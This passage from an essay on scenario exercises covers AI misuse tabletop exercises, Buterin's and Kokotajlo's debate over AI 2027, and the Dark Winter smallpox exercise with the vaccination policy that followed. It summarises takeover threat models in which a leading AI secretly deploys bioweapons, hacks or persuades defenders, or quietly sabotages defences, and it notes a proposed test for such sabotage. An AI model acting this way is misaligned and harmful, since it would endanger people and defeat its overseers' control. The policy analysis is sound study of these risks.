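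- In Viral Uplift, somebody accidentally releases a virus designed with AI. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report ten runs with 119 participants, whose first priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.
- In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of fifteen to twenty senior officials faced criminals using a fictional AI model that their own government had funded. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, found that without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, the officials spent their time debating whether they were in one.

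Players facing a virus asked for biological surveillance, and players facing a cyberattack asked for people who could analyse one. These requests do not show which to fund first, because the designers' choice of crisis largely determined them. A request that comes up in very different crises deserves more weight. In the American exercises on China and on rogue agents, and in the European ones, players wanted their governments to be better at judging what an AI system can do. The European officials wanted to do this without relying on the company that made the system, whereas many of the Americans facing rogue agents thought their government might need the AI companies' help, because most of the experts work there.

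The exercises also record which capabilities participants asked for, but don't test whether those would have worked. Smith and colleagues plan to run Robot Insurgency again with players who already have some of them. If those players still can't agree on a response, governments will know before they spend money on these capabilities that they may not be enough.

### Buterin gives the defenders better technology

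Scenario writers usually think harder about the attacker than about the people under attack. Vitalik Buterin (2025) builds *My response to AI 2027* on this point. In AI 2027's race ending, AI systems secretly infect most of humanity with biological weapons and then trigger them with a chemical spray. In the same story, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin objects that people with that technology would have better defences against disease than we have today. In effect, he argues that the steps are not cotenable.

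His counter-measures begin with things engineers are already working on. He guesses that better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, that telling people within hours that they are infected could cut it by a factor of three, and that simple ways of boosting immunity could cut it by a factor of 1.5. If the effects multiply, together they cut the spread by a factor of 18. Somebody with measles infects perhaps 15 others in an unprotected population. With these measures, each case would infect fewer than one other person on average, so even measles would die out. Constant genetic monitoring of air and water would make it hard to spread a new virus undetected.

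These figures are guesses, and multiplying them may overstate the protection, since a person who stays at home after a positive test gets little extra benefit from the filters at work. But Buterin's argument doesn't require perfect defences, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, and a good chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it.

He accepts that the defences would work only under three conditions. The leading AI must not control the local authorities that run them, it must not be able to hack them all at once, and it must not persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves. He expects software developers to guard against hacking by using AI tools to find the flaws in their code before they release it. He wants people to have their own loyal AI systems to protect them from persuasion.

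Changing the defenders in the scenario also changes which policies make sense. In AI 2027, survival depends on whether the leading AI has good intentions. Buterin agrees that slowing down, making AI safer and requiring openness from the laboratories would all help, and he favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware. But he argues that if safety depends on others keeping up with the leader, racing to put one country or company far ahead makes things worse, as does blanket hostility to openly published AI models.

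Kokotajlo (2025), one of AI 2027's writers, answered him the next day in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Kokotajlo agreed that building up a single dominant AI was dangerous, that hostility to open models was risky, and that careful preparation could defeat any particular weapon. But he doubted that anybody would be in a position to prepare. In his story nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal, so no loyal AI can design the filters or check the leader's arguments. AI systems that companies and governments trusted could fund many impressive defences and quietly neglect the ones that mattered. He also thought that defenders six months behind would probably lose.

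Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that rolling out physical infrastructure takes years anyway, so six months might not make much difference. He also suggested testing for sabotage by having human experts list promising defences and compare their list with the AI's. If the AI keeps missing good ideas, its owners should be suspicious. Kokotajlo thought people would argue about what the omissions meant and do nothing.

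Kokotajlo and Buterin disagree less about filters than about whether a trustworthy AI nearly as capable as the leading one would exist when people needed it. Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another, so the gap between them could serve as a signpost. He challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, with a page on what people could start building now, a page on where the story changes, and up to three on what follows. He predicted Buterin would find that nobody could build the loyal systems before 2028, and that by then the leading AI might already be working against anyone who tried.

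That is a good use of a rival scenario, because Buterin would have to say who installs the defences and when. A government could fit the filters and lamps before he answers, since they would help against ordinary influenza and don't require trusting any AI. Spreading powerful models is harder to judge. Buterin wants defenders to have them, but in the AI example a freely available model stops the payments.

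### Dark Winter and smallpox vaccination

On 22 and 23 June 2001, former officials met at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington to play the National Security Council in an exercise called Dark Winter. The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies and three other organisations had designed it. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself.

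The scenario began on 9 December 2002. Doctors in Oklahoma City had confirmed about twenty cases of smallpox, and Georgia and Pennsylvania had more suspected cases. Smallpox kills about three in ten unvaccinated people who catch it, and it had been extinct in nature since the 1970s. Unknown to the players, terrorists had infected 3,000 people by releasing the virus in shopping centres in three states. The United States had stopped vaccinating the public in 1972 and had about 12 million usable doses left.

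The players chose to vaccinate people who had been near the patients and to keep some doses for the armed forces. By their second meeting, six days later in the scenario, there were 2,000 cases in 15 states and the vaccine was running out. By the third, on 22 December, there were 16,000 cases in 25 states, 1,000 people had died, and the disease had reached ten other countries. The vaccine had run out, and states were closing their borders. When the players asked for the worst case, the organisers told them that the fourth generation of infections could bring three million cases and a million deaths.

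That figure depended on how many people each patient infected. Tara O'Toole, Michael Mair and Thomas Inglesby explained in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002) that they had assumed ten. They had looked at 34 occasions on which travellers brought smallpox into countries free of it, and relied on the few they thought most like their scenario. Starting from 3,000 people, ten infections each gives 30,000 cases in the second generation, then 300,000, then three million. If each patient infects three others instead, the fourth generation is 81,000.

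Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in late 2001 that in most past smallpox outbreaks each patient had infected fewer than two others on average. Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, who modelled smallpox in modern populations, put the number between 3.5 and 6 before any control measures. The designers could reply that they meant their figure of ten for the first round of infections, in winter, among unvaccinated people whose doctors did not yet suspect smallpox. This defence is fair for the first 30,000 cases but much weaker for the later rounds, because by then the whole country would know about the epidemic and many people would stay at home. The organisers called the three million a worst case, but people remembered that number.

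Nunn and Keating described Dark Winter to Congress in July 2001. Randall Larsen, one of its designers, later recalled briefing Vice-President Dick Cheney about it on 20 September, nine days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The anthrax letters followed within weeks, and as the administration prepared for war with Iraq, officials feared that Iraq had kept stocks of smallpox. These events probably influenced what happened next more than the exercise did. But Dark Winter had given officials a detailed picture of a smallpox attack, and people who wanted wider vaccination often cited it.

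The government took two counter-measures. In November 2001 it ordered another 155 million doses of vaccine for $428 million, to build a stockpile large enough for everyone. On 13 December 2002, President George W. Bush announced that the armed forces would start vaccinating about half a million people, and that the government would ask about as many health workers to volunteer for vaccination. Up to ten million more health and emergency workers were to follow. Bush said he had no information that an attack was imminent.

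The military vaccinated more than 450,000 people by the end of May 2003. The civilian programme largely failed, reaching only 39,213 people by the end of 2003, about 8 per cent of the half million that officials had hoped for in the first stage. Many hospitals refused to take part. Workers wanted to know who would pay if the vaccine made them ill, and Congress did not pass a compensation law until April. In March doctors began to report heart problems in people who had just had the vaccine. Christine Casey and colleagues reviewed the civilian reports up to October and counted 100 serious ones, including 21 cases of heart inflammation and three deaths, though they could not show that the vaccine had caused the deaths. Nobody found smallpox in Iraq. In 2005 the Institute of Medicine criticised the government for never properly explaining why it wanted so many people vaccinated.

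The case for vaccinating workers depended on the scenario much more than the case for stockpiling vaccine did. A dose kept in a freezer cost less than three dollars and harmed nobody, so the stockpile made sense whether each patient would infect two people or ten, and even if an attack was very unlikely. Vaccination carried a small but immediate risk. The old vaccine had killed roughly one in a million first-time recipients, so vaccinating ten million workers might kill about ten. If vaccinating them would save 1,000 lives in an attack, the programme would save lives on average only if the chance of an attack was above 1 per cent. If it would save 100,000, a chance above 0.01 per cent would be enough. An official who took the three million cases as the likely result would therefore support vaccination at a lower chance of attack than a colleague who expected a smaller outbreak.

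Samuel Bozzette and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere made a more careful comparison in *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy* (early 2003). They considered several scenarios, from a hoax to a large release at airports, and asked which policy would save the most lives in each. They favoured vaccinating health workers in advance unless an attack was very unlikely, but favoured vaccinating the public in advance only if a national attack or several attacks at once were likely. Their analysis gave some support to the first stage of Bush's programme, but nobody could say with confidence how likely an attack was, and volunteers had to judge that for themselves.

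A single frightening story suited Dark Winter, since few politicians had thought about an epidemic at all, and the players quickly discovered that they had too little vaccine. To decide how many healthy people to vaccinate, however, officials needed to change the doubtful number and see whether they would still make the same choice. They would still choose to stockpile vaccine whichever number they used. The stockpile also proved useful in a situation that the exercise had not covered. In 2022, when mpox, a related disease, spread through the United States, health officials used a newer and safer vaccine that the government had bought in case of smallpox.
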